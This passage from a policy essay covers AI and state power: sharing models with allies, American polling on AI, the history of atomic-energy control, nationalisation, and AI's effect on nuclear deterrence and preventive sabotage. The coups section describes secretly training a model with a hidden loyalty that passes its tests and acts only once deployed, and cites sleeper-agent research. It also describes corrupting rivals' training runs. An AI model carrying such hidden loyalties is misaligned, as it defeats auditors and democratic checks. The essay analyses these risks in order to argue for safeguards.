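| The ally has no alternative (q = 0) | −1 | 0 | Refuse |
| A leak is likelier (p = 15%) | −3 | −1.5 | Refuse |
| A leak is likelier, but the rival will soon catch up anyway (p = 15%, L = 20) | 0 | −1.5 | Share |
| The ally has no alternative and never receives the weights (q = 0, p = 2%) | 2.2 | 0 | Share |

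*A worked example with assumed numbers*

In the starting case, sharing with the ally stops being worthwhile once the chance of a leak passes about 11 per cent. The state can lower that chance by running the model on its own computers and letting the ally send it questions, which was not possible with a bomb design. A leak also does less harm as the rival catches up, so the state may reasonably refuse an ally access in January and grant it in June.

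C can be negative. An ally with its own system may strengthen the alliance, so the state has less reason to fear the consequences of refusing to share. This is roughly what happened with Britain. The McMahon Act led the British to spend years duplicating work and considerably damaged their trust, but the bomb they built served the Western alliance, so the refusal did fairly little harm to the United States. The Act also protected less than Congress thought, since Fuchs had already given Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, though it did limit what he could learn after he returned to Britain in 1946.

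The terms of the formula favoured sharing with the EU in 2026. ENISA needed only to query the model, the EU already had a strong OpenAI model, and the flaws ENISA found would often be in software that Americans also use. A leak was still possible, since outsiders had gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day. The formula omits scarce computing power, which was reportedly one of the White House's main reasons for refusing in April.

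## Public distrust of companies and of the state

Allied governments negotiated for months to get Mythos. Many Americans would prefer companies to build such systems more slowly or not at all. A government that obtains one has to plan for how those Americans will react.

People may distrust the technology, the companies that build it, their own government or foreign governments. If they distrust the technology, they want officials to keep dangerous systems off the market. A government can do that by restricting a system, or it can avoid the argument by keeping the system secret. If people distrust the companies, they want outside testing and disclosure, and a government that wants to take over a system has a reason the public would support.

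People who distrust their own government also want disclosure, but they don't want the state to be the only one with access. Distrust of foreign governments, by contrast, is a reason to keep a system from foreigners, hide its abilities from rivals, and build the next one quickly.

The risk of a public backlash is a reason to hide a system only if the system is likely to stay secret. Suppose people would be twice as angry about discovering a hidden system as about an honest announcement. A government that cared only about minimizing this anger would hide the system if it thought the chance of discovery was below 50%.

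### What Americans told pollsters

Large majorities of Americans distrust both AI and the companies building it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. More respondents worried about people using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 per cent). The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to 최 in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선*.

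Americans want the government to do more about AI, but they disapprove of how it has handled the technology. In a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, 74 per cent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Democrats have no clear advantage. An NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters in February and March found that they trusted neither party to deal with AI, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

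There is less evidence on whether the public distrusts the state's use of AI. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that more voters disapproved than approved of every government use her poll tested. But she describes these uses as multibillion-dollar contracts for large technology companies in areas such as policing and immigration. Voters could object to such contracts because of the companies, the cost or the immigration policy, without distrusting the government's use of AI in general.

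Americans care about rivalry with China, but they care more about safety when they have to choose. 최 writes that Quinnipiac found 69 per cent thought it important to compete with China on AI. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81 per cent put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14 per cent chose the reverse. A poll of 2,051 adults described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but most also wanted development to slow down.

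### How the wording changes the answer

Commentators often cite polls without saying who conducted them. Joel Thayer, who had sided with the Pentagon against Anthropic, cited two from September 2026 in Townhall. One found that 63 per cent of respondents believed superintelligence could destroy humanity. The other found that a majority, including Trump voters, wanted an immediate halt to its development.

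The 63 per cent matches a poll of 2,064 American adults that the firm Public First conducted online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks the figure down into 17 per cent who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent who saw a significant risk and 26 per cent who saw a moderate one. A month later, a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about several dangers, and 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A campaigner can therefore cite 73, 63, 33 or 17 per cent as the share of Americans who fear extinction, depending on the poll and the level of concern counted.

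Thayer's claim about a halt is harder to match to a poll. He may mean a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. Common Dreams reports that 68 per cent of them, including 63 per cent of Republicans, supported a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. The question combined the two measures, so the result can't show how many people wanted only one of them. Thayer can't mean the Politico poll, in which 44 per cent of Trump voters supported a pause and 40 per cent opposed one.

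Survey results also depend on the choices offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, shows this especially well because the same voters made several choices.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
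| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a bill with a pause and a ban | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| The same poll | The same voters | Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% standards, 21% ban |

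*American polls on slowing or stopping AI*

Most voters in the last poll preferred a ban to no rules, but most also preferred rules to a ban. Strong support for a ban may therefore reflect opposition to leaving AI unregulated. Support for banning a local data centre also depended on the alternative. It was 57 per cent when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38 per cent when the alternative came with safeguards.

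Polls on who should be in charge are just as sensitive to wording. In December 2025 Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that voters were almost evenly split between having the technology industry (28 per cent), state governments (26 per cent) and Congress (24 per cent) oversee AI, while only 11 per cent chose the president. When voters could rate each body separately in May 2026, more than half gave a great deal of responsibility to both the industry and the federal government, according to Fox News. When the AI Policy Institute offered only two answers, voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 per cent.

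Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes closest to covering superintelligence itself. The polling firm surveyed 2,000 adults in September and October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. It first defined "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and told respondents that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. Sixty-four per cent then said that nobody should develop it before confirming that it was safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, including 30 per cent who said "never". About 65 per cent thought the power it would give its creator was a good reason not to build it.

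Respondents most wanted international scientific organisations to decide how to develop advanced AI, followed by national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. A year later, over half of the American voters in another Bryson Gillette study opposed companies building superintelligent systems (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). This result doesn't show whether they would accept such systems if the government built them, and none of these polls covered whether a government should keep a finished system secret.

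### Other countries

Americans are not unusually nervous about AI. Politico's pollsters asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain) whether work on more powerful models should pause or continue. Depending on the country, 45 to 51 per cent supported a pause and 31 to 40 per cent wanted the work to continue, the Ukrainian site Irtafax reports.

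Trust in government varies far more. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India 89 per cent did, compared with 44 per cent in the United States and 22 per cent in Greece. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Many foreigners would therefore be sceptical of a government that said it was withholding a powerful system for the good of the world.

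Pew did not survey China, but an Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, against 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos's online sample in China is more urban and better educated than the country's population, and some respondents may avoid criticising a technology their government promotes. The question was also about everyday products, so the answers are weak evidence of attitudes to superintelligence or state secrecy. But if American officials believe that public opposition will slow their own work and not China's, they have another reason to keep Americans uninformed.

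### The fight over atomic energy

The United States has already had one public fight over who should control a secret technology, the atomic bomb. While the bomb was still secret, its critics had no success. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures at the Chicago laboratory for a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had first published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. The petition went through official channels, and Truman almost certainly did not see it before Hiroshima.

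That October, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department had drafted. The May-Johnson bill would have put a part-time commission in charge of atomic energy and let serving military officers sit on it or run its daily work. The commission would have had wide powers over nuclear research, and breaches of secrecy would have carried long prison sentences. May's committee held one day of public hearings and expected that to be enough.

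Scientists at Chicago, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge objected to the bill because they feared that the army would control ordinary physics and that secrecy would choke research. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence had endorsed it, so the younger scientists campaigned against the advice of the most famous people in their field. They formed local associations, went to Washington, briefed reporters and members of Congress, and won a second day of hearings. Truman withdrew his support. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for a full-time civilian commission.

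News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada nearly undid the plan for civilian control in February 1946. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board that could review almost everything the commission did. After receiving many protest letters, senators settled for a liaison committee that could raise objections. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories on 1 January 1947.

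The campaign moved the bomb from military to civilian control, but the government still owned the factories and all the material for making bombs. Secrecy also became stricter. Congress replaced a section of McMahon's draft on spreading information with one on controlling it, which allowed the death sentence for passing secrets with intent to harm the country. Civilian control did have real effects. When the armed forces asked for custody of the bombs in 1948, Truman refused.

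Civilian officials were just as willing to hide things from the public. In April 1947 a commission memorandum ordered officials to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

Manhattan Project scientists had considerable influence only after August 1945. Some of those who petitioned unsuccessfully in July succeeded a few months later, when the war was over and everyone knew the bomb existed. A December 2026 essay in Common Dreams draws the lesson from the project that scientists "possess considerable influence", but AI researchers who objected to a secret project would be in the position of the July petitioners.

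### The coup argument

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, gives people a reason to distrust a secret state project even if they trust the officials running it. Its argument has roughly five premises:

1. Seizing power has always required the help of many people, such as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse.
2. AI will become able to do much of their work.
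3. Whoever controls the AI could make it loyal to a few leaders instead of to the law.
4. If only those leaders have the best systems, nobody else can match them.
5. Someone in that position might use the systems to take power.

History strongly supports the first premise. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers hesitated to use force, and legislators got into the National Assembly and voted the decree down within hours.

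The second is less certain. A coup needs people to arrest legislators and hold the streets, and replacing them with robots would require factories and years of visible production. AI could much sooner replace the people who read intercepted messages, compile lists of opponents and break into networks. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance concerned this kind of work. A plotter who used AI for it would still need some soldiers, but fewer people would know enough to object.

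For the third premise, Davidson and colleagues describe two kinds of loyalty. A head of state could openly order government systems to obey him personally. Alternatively, someone inside an AI project could secretly train a model to serve him, so that it passed its tests and acted on its hidden loyalty only after the armed forces had deployed it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that something of this sort is technically possible. The researchers trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But they planted the behaviour themselves as part of an experiment, whereas a plotter would have to do it without colleagues noticing and while auditors were looking for it.

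The fourth premise depends on the gap between the small group's AI and the AI available to everyone else in its own country. The premise is false while several American companies sell similar models, but a national project that absorbed the leading companies and bought up their chips could widen the gap. One objection is that leading developers are only months apart, so the group would soon face opponents with similar AI. This objection holds only if those opponents are in the same country, because a rival system in Beijing would not help an American court or legislature oppose the group.

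Nobody can reliably estimate how likely the fifth premise is to be true. President Truman had the world's only atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to seize power at home, but they would have been little use for that because a bomb can't replace an official who refuses an order.

Davidson and colleagues don't propose open release, which could put powerful AI in the hands of terrorists and hostile states. They want projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit systems for secret loyalties and share access among several institutions, and they want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. A government could do all of this while keeping the weights secure and barring the public from using the model, but not while hiding the system from everyone outside a small group.

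The argument therefore justifies distrust of exclusive access, whether a president or a chief executive has it. It doesn't show that a coup is likely, but even a small risk is enough to justify the safeguards, because they are a minor burden compared with the loss of a democracy. Only a much larger risk would justify refusing to have a state project at all.

### Public ownership

Ackerman's October 2026 call to nationalise the AI companies starts from distrust of their owners. Supporters of public ownership can argue that a few executives are making decisions that affect everyone, and that voters can remove a government but not a board of directors. They can also point to the owners' wealth. According to the December essay in Common Dreams, when Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, its founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion by the end of the first day.

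Some proposals stop short of a full takeover. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the public should own half of each large AI company, and senior Trump administration officials reportedly discussed taking shares or part of the profits. Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute in June 2026, calls these ideas "soft" nationalisation and opposes them along with the "hard" kind.

Thierer mainly argues that nobody knows in advance which technical approaches and businesses will work. Competition reveals this, because firms try different things and many fail. Once the government is an owner, officials have to decide which firms to support and which uses are acceptable, and politics replaces competition. He also fears for free speech, since AI systems handle information. He would rather address concerns about wealth or safety through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

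This is a good argument against a state monopoly on a commercial technology, and the history of atomic energy partly supports it. In 1954 Congress gave up part of the monopoly it had created eight years earlier and let private companies own reactors under licence. The argument is weaker against a minority stake, which need not stop other firms from competing. It also doesn't address the complaint that competition pushes companies to release systems too soon.

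A government that owned half of a developer would lose half the profits whenever it kept a product off the market, so it would have more reason to release it. Full nationalisation would remove the private owners who might object to withholding, but also the supplier that might refuse an improper order, as Anthropic did. It would also give the government all of the companies' power, which should concern anyone who distrusts the companies because they concentrate power.

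### Whether opinion has changed a release

There is little evidence that public opinion has changed a government's decision to release or withhold an AI system. The White House shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 after a warning from Amazon, and restored it after talks with Anthropic. Neither decision followed a public campaign. On 29 September Trump announced a voluntary accord with AI companies. The next day Quinnipiac reported that 86 per cent of Americans wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

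Pressure from inside the industry has a better record. Thayer recounts in Townhall that more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier". Anthropic's chief executive then published an essay calling for slower progress, and other executives agreed. The September accord then committed developers to having outside evaluators in their laboratories, but it left release decisions with the companies. Public alarm may have made it harder for the executives to ignore their staff, but pressure from employees explains the sequence of events at least as well.

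Customer complaints have reversed a release decision at least once. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users complained, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Those users wanted more access, however, and could threaten to cancel their subscriptions. Citizens who want a government to withhold a system have no equally quick way to put pressure on it.

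The public can still influence AI development through elections. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. In November, Sanders was urging what he called the "new Democratic majority" to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, according to Common Dreams. If Congress passed such a law, voters would have changed what companies may build as well as what they may release. A classified government project might still escape the law unless Congress wrote it to cover the state and gave someone the clearance to check.

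No public evidence shows that a government has hidden a powerful AI system to avoid a backlash. But a government that hid one successfully would leave no such evidence, so the lack of known cases is only weak reassurance.

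## Nuclear-armed rivals: deterrence, sabotage and preventive attack

A government that hides an AI system from its own voters may still fail to hide it from Russia or China. Officials there would worry mainly about what the system could do to their country, and less about safety tests or share prices. Because both countries have nuclear weapons, they can also limit what the system's owner gains from it.

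### Why nuclear-armed states are hard to coerce

A state has second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. When both sides have it, whichever attacks first can expect to be devastated in return. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider this central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war.

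Nuclear deterrence also protects weak states from strong ones. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, made this argument on the podcast 80,000 Hours. They said disputes between nuclear states depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more about the outcome and will run the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited influence over anything Russia considers vital. The United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, but the United States still struggles to make North Korea do anything it seriously objects to.

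An AI system that made its owner richer or better at conventional war would therefore not let the owner dictate terms to a nuclear-armed rival. To do that, the owner would need to be able to find and destroy the rival's nuclear weapons, shoot them down in flight, or block the order to fire them.

It would also have to be very sure of success. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for when a nuclear first strike would be worthwhile. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys every weapon, D the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attack itself. The value of winning, V, then has to satisfy

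V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. If the strike has an even chance of complete success, winning must be worth more than 1,020 to justify it. The figure falls to about 122 at 90 per cent and about 20 at 99 per cent, so nearly all the danger of an attack arises when complete success is close to certain.

Those points are hard to get. If a country has 110 hidden submarines and mobile launchers, and an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attacker will destroy all 110 only about one time in three. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, it needs about a 99.9 per cent chance against each. If its misses tend to happen together, the attacker is more likely to destroy every weapon, but more weapons survive when it fails.

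### Submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could help by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellite images of a submarine's wake. But the attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, and the other side could jam its sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed just one could be ruined by the retaliation.

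Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks the main obstacle to detecting submarines from space has been money. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to design and build. A country with a large AI lead could then afford dense constellations of radar and laser satellites. Radar works at night and through cloud, and can sometimes pick up the wake of a moving submarine. He says pulses of laser light can detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface.

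Lasers need clear weather, though, and Pimpale concedes that satellites would reveal submarines only some of the time. Underwater drones would have to follow the submarines the rest of the time. Winter-Levy points out that most such drones have low endurance and limited ability to communicate covertly, and that Russian and Chinese submarines tend to stay near home, where their navies can protect them. He cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick which concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. That forecast assumes technology develops at roughly its usual speed.

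One side can fall behind for a while, as the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even then, according to Winter-Levy, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

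Mobile launchers are probably more vulnerable. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which move between hiding places. American satellites and other sensors probably already collect more data on these trucks than analysts can examine. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train a model on. The model wouldn't have to find each truck exactly. In most unclassified studies, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing that area reduces the number of warheads needed.

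A country can cheaply make its truck-mounted missiles harder to find. It can hang netting over roads, build decoys, or drive its launchers faster, and in a crisis it could shoot down satellites to open a gap in surveillance. None of this needs advanced AI, so a country that was years behind in AI could still do most of it.

AI can also help a state hide its weapons. Edward Geist of RAND has argued that AI could improve military deception as much as surveillance. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his description of AI as a "fog of war machine". An attacker who had found 110 apparent launchers would need to know how many were decoys, and how many real launchers its model had learned to filter out.

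### Missile defence

A defender has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads. Winter-Levy cites talk of the United States spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. If interceptors stopped 90 per cent of the 200 warheads from one submarine, 20 would still get through.

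The attacker has usually had the economic advantage too. Pimpale explains this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. Pimpale claims that AI could reverse this. If interceptors fell to $100,000 each while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, it would make sense to build tens of thousands of interceptors and keep them in orbit.

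His own figures don't support that conclusion. A tenfold fall in costs would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Getting to $100,000 would take a hundredfold fall.

Even the tenfold fall looks ambitious. Pimpale examines the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration and sales another 21 or 22 per cent. The rest, 31 to 51 per cent, is the cost of producing what they sell. If AI did all the research, administration and sales work for free, total costs would fall by between a half and about two thirds. For a tenfold fall, production costs, which include materials and the wages of welders and technicians, would also have to drop by about 70 to 80 per cent. But Pimpale argues that many purchased parts are expensive mainly because of the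 engineering and testing behind them. His example is the star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing. It can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

A rival would also have warning of a system like this, because building it would take years and many rocket launches. The rival could use that time to add missiles and decoys or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles.

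### Command systems

An attacker might instead try to stop the rival's leaders from ordering retaliation. The United States has more than 150 systems for detecting an attack, deciding on a response and passing on orders, and some states have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. AI can't do much against a bunker that would survive a direct nuclear hit, but it might help an attacker break into the command networks.

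Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and also the most uncertain. A cyber attack that delayed a response by an hour, without disabling the whole system, could give the attacker time to hunt for launchers. Models are already very good at finding flaws in software, and a model that could find hundreds in a bank's software might find a few in a warning system.

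The attacker can't rehearse properly, because it would have to test its software on a copy of a secret network that it only partly understood. If it hid inside the real network for months to learn more, the rival might discover it and conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. This would be a serious problem for the "splendid first cyber strike" that Mitre described to the Senate, at least if the targets included nuclear forces.

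Cutting leaders off from their nuclear forces may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to fire. The commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if an attack appeared to have destroyed the national leadership.

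### Speed, certainty and fear

Lalwani and Winter-Levy's case depends on rivals being able to adapt before the leader can turn new AI abilities into a military advantage. They accept that their case would be weaker if AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months.

Some advantages would also be invisible to rivals. Anyone can count new satellites, but a government might locate a rival's launchers by using a secret model to analyse data it already had. The rival wouldn't know that it needed more camouflage netting. Of the ways AI could threaten a nuclear arsenal, this one gives a government the strongest reason to keep its best system secret.

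Acting on the information would still be an enormous gamble. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on a claim that nobody could test beforehand.

An AI model could be useful to a government even if it could not guarantee that a first strike would succeed. Most academic specialists think that if a first strike destroyed 90 per cent of an arsenal, the remaining 10 per cent would make the attack pointless. American policy has long followed another view, called damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, a model that made retaliation less destructive would make American threats more credible, even if nobody planned to carry them out.

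All of this reasoning is about technology people can roughly imagine. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. But for a model a few months ahead of its competitors, Lalwani and Winter-Levy's argument is stronger, because the attacker needs several difficult things to work on the same day and would fail if even a small part of the defender's arsenal survived.

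A state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent could do harm long before anyone was able to destroy it. It might speed up its launchers, give junior officers authority to fire, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack. Each of these steps makes retaliation more certain but also makes an accidental war more likely. A state that was losing ground might even automate the decision to launch. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that they have not agreed on what this means and have no way to enforce it.

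### When a preventive attack would pay

A rival that feared a new AI system could also attack the system instead of protecting its arsenal. The decision comes down to a comparison of costs and benefits. Let q be the chance that the attack works, p the chance that the system would otherwise bring its owner dominance, L the loss to the attacker if it did, and C the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. The attack is worthwhile if

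q × p × L > C

If L is 100, p is 0.3 and q is 0.5, the left side is 15, so the rival should attack if it expects its losses from attacking to be less than 15.

An open attack on a nuclear-armed owner would almost certainly do the attacker more harm than good. Suppose that nuclear retaliation would do the attacker 500 units of harm. A 3 per cent chance of retaliation then adds 15 units of expected harm, enough to cancel the whole benefit of attacking. An open attack would make sense only if the attacker was almost sure that the owner wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons, or thought that the owner's dominance was both likely and about as bad as nuclear war.

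Covert sabotage has a much smaller downside for the attacker. An intruder might corrupt training data or introduce small errors into a training run, and the developer could easily mistake the result for an ordinary bug. If sabotage has only a 20 per cent chance of working, its benefit is 6, but its downside might be just 2.

It may only delay the project, though. The Stuxnet computer worm, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them and carried on. To allow for this, multiply the benefit by k, the share of the danger that the attack removes:

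q × p × k × L > C

The value of k depends on how far behind the attacker is. A six-month delay greatly helps a state that is four months behind, because it can overtake the leader in that time, but it changes very little for a state that is three years behind.

| Attack | q | k | Benefit | Cost | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open strike on an owner without nuclear weapons | 0.5 | 1 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
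| The same strike, with a 5% chance of nuclear retaliation | 0.5 | 1 | 15 | 35 | No |
| Covert sabotage that ends the project | 0.2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Covert sabotage that delays it, by a distant rival | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| Covert sabotage that delays it, by a close rival | 0.2 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 2 | Yes |

*A worked example with assumed numbers: p = 0.3, L = 100*

The historical record fits this pattern fairly well. Israeli aircraft bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and neither country had nuclear weapons. Israel acknowledged the first raid at once but did not officially confirm the second until 2018. Barnett and Scher also list covert American cyber sabotage of the nuclear programme in North Korea, which does have nuclear weapons.

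The main exception came in June 2025, when Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used drones smuggled deep into Russia to destroy bombers of a type that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not reply with a nuclear weapon. The two countries were already at war, and the raid left Russia's missiles and submarines untouched, but it shows that nuclear weapons don't deter every open attack. A state that bombed one data centre might also avoid nuclear retaliation, but it would be taking that risk to stop an AI project that might never have hurt it.

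Citing Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's RAND working paper on preventive attack, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would keep their estimate of p low. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and think a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself very quickly. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more dangerous.

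*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much gloomier conclusion about AI than about nuclear weapons. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives because its rival fears retaliation. According to the paper, waiting offers no such safety in an AI race, because whoever builds AGI first will dominate everyone else completely. But this assumes that AGI would defeat a nuclear deterrent, which Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt. If the deterrent survives, a state that loses the AI race can still refuse the winner's demands, so it has much less reason to attack.

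### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the system mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). They argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that the rival alone controlled, so any such project would invite sabotage, and that states that understood this would be less likely to start one.

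The threats would rise in steps:

1. Spying on the rival's project to learn how far it has got.
2. Covert cyber operations that spoil training runs or corrupt models.
3. More damaging and more open cyber attacks on data centres.
4. Physical destruction of data centres or of the factories that supply their chips.

Under nuclear deterrence, or MAD, a state retaliates after an enemy attacks, whereas under MAIM it acts before a rival's AI project succeeds, so the rival gets nothing for its money. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb. They hope MAIM would hold off a dangerous bid for superintelligence for some years, until states could agree on something more stable.

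For this to work, each side must be able to see roughly what the other is doing and to damage it. The proposal therefore asks states not to protect their data centres so heavily that only an extreme attack could stop them. It also asks them to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage and how they would respond, and eventually to accept inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They think it could give one state an overwhelming lead, or produce a system that nobody controls. A state's allies would have as much reason as its enemies to fear an uncontrolled system, so they might also want the project stopped.

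### Whether the threat would work

Critics of MAIM have mostly compared it with the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAD has a clear red line, because everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened, but that AI development has no comparable moment. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis also makes a clearly communicated red line one of the conditions for deterrence. He doubts that a recursion would serve as one, because it might start and finish within days or weeks, before a rival could respond.

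Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts have a recursion taking months or years, and that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyber attack without saying how destructive the attack would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But attacking a power grid is a distinct act that a state can avoid, whereas AI companies hand over a little more of their research to AI every month. Two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a company had crossed the line, and the company might not know either.

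A rival would also find it hard to see what was happening, because satellite images don't reveal what a data centre's chips are calculating. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned in their commentary on the proposal that a government acting on poor intelligence might sabotage an ordinary commercial project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, and a good reason to want more openness between rivals, but it doesn't show that states would get the openness MAIM needs.

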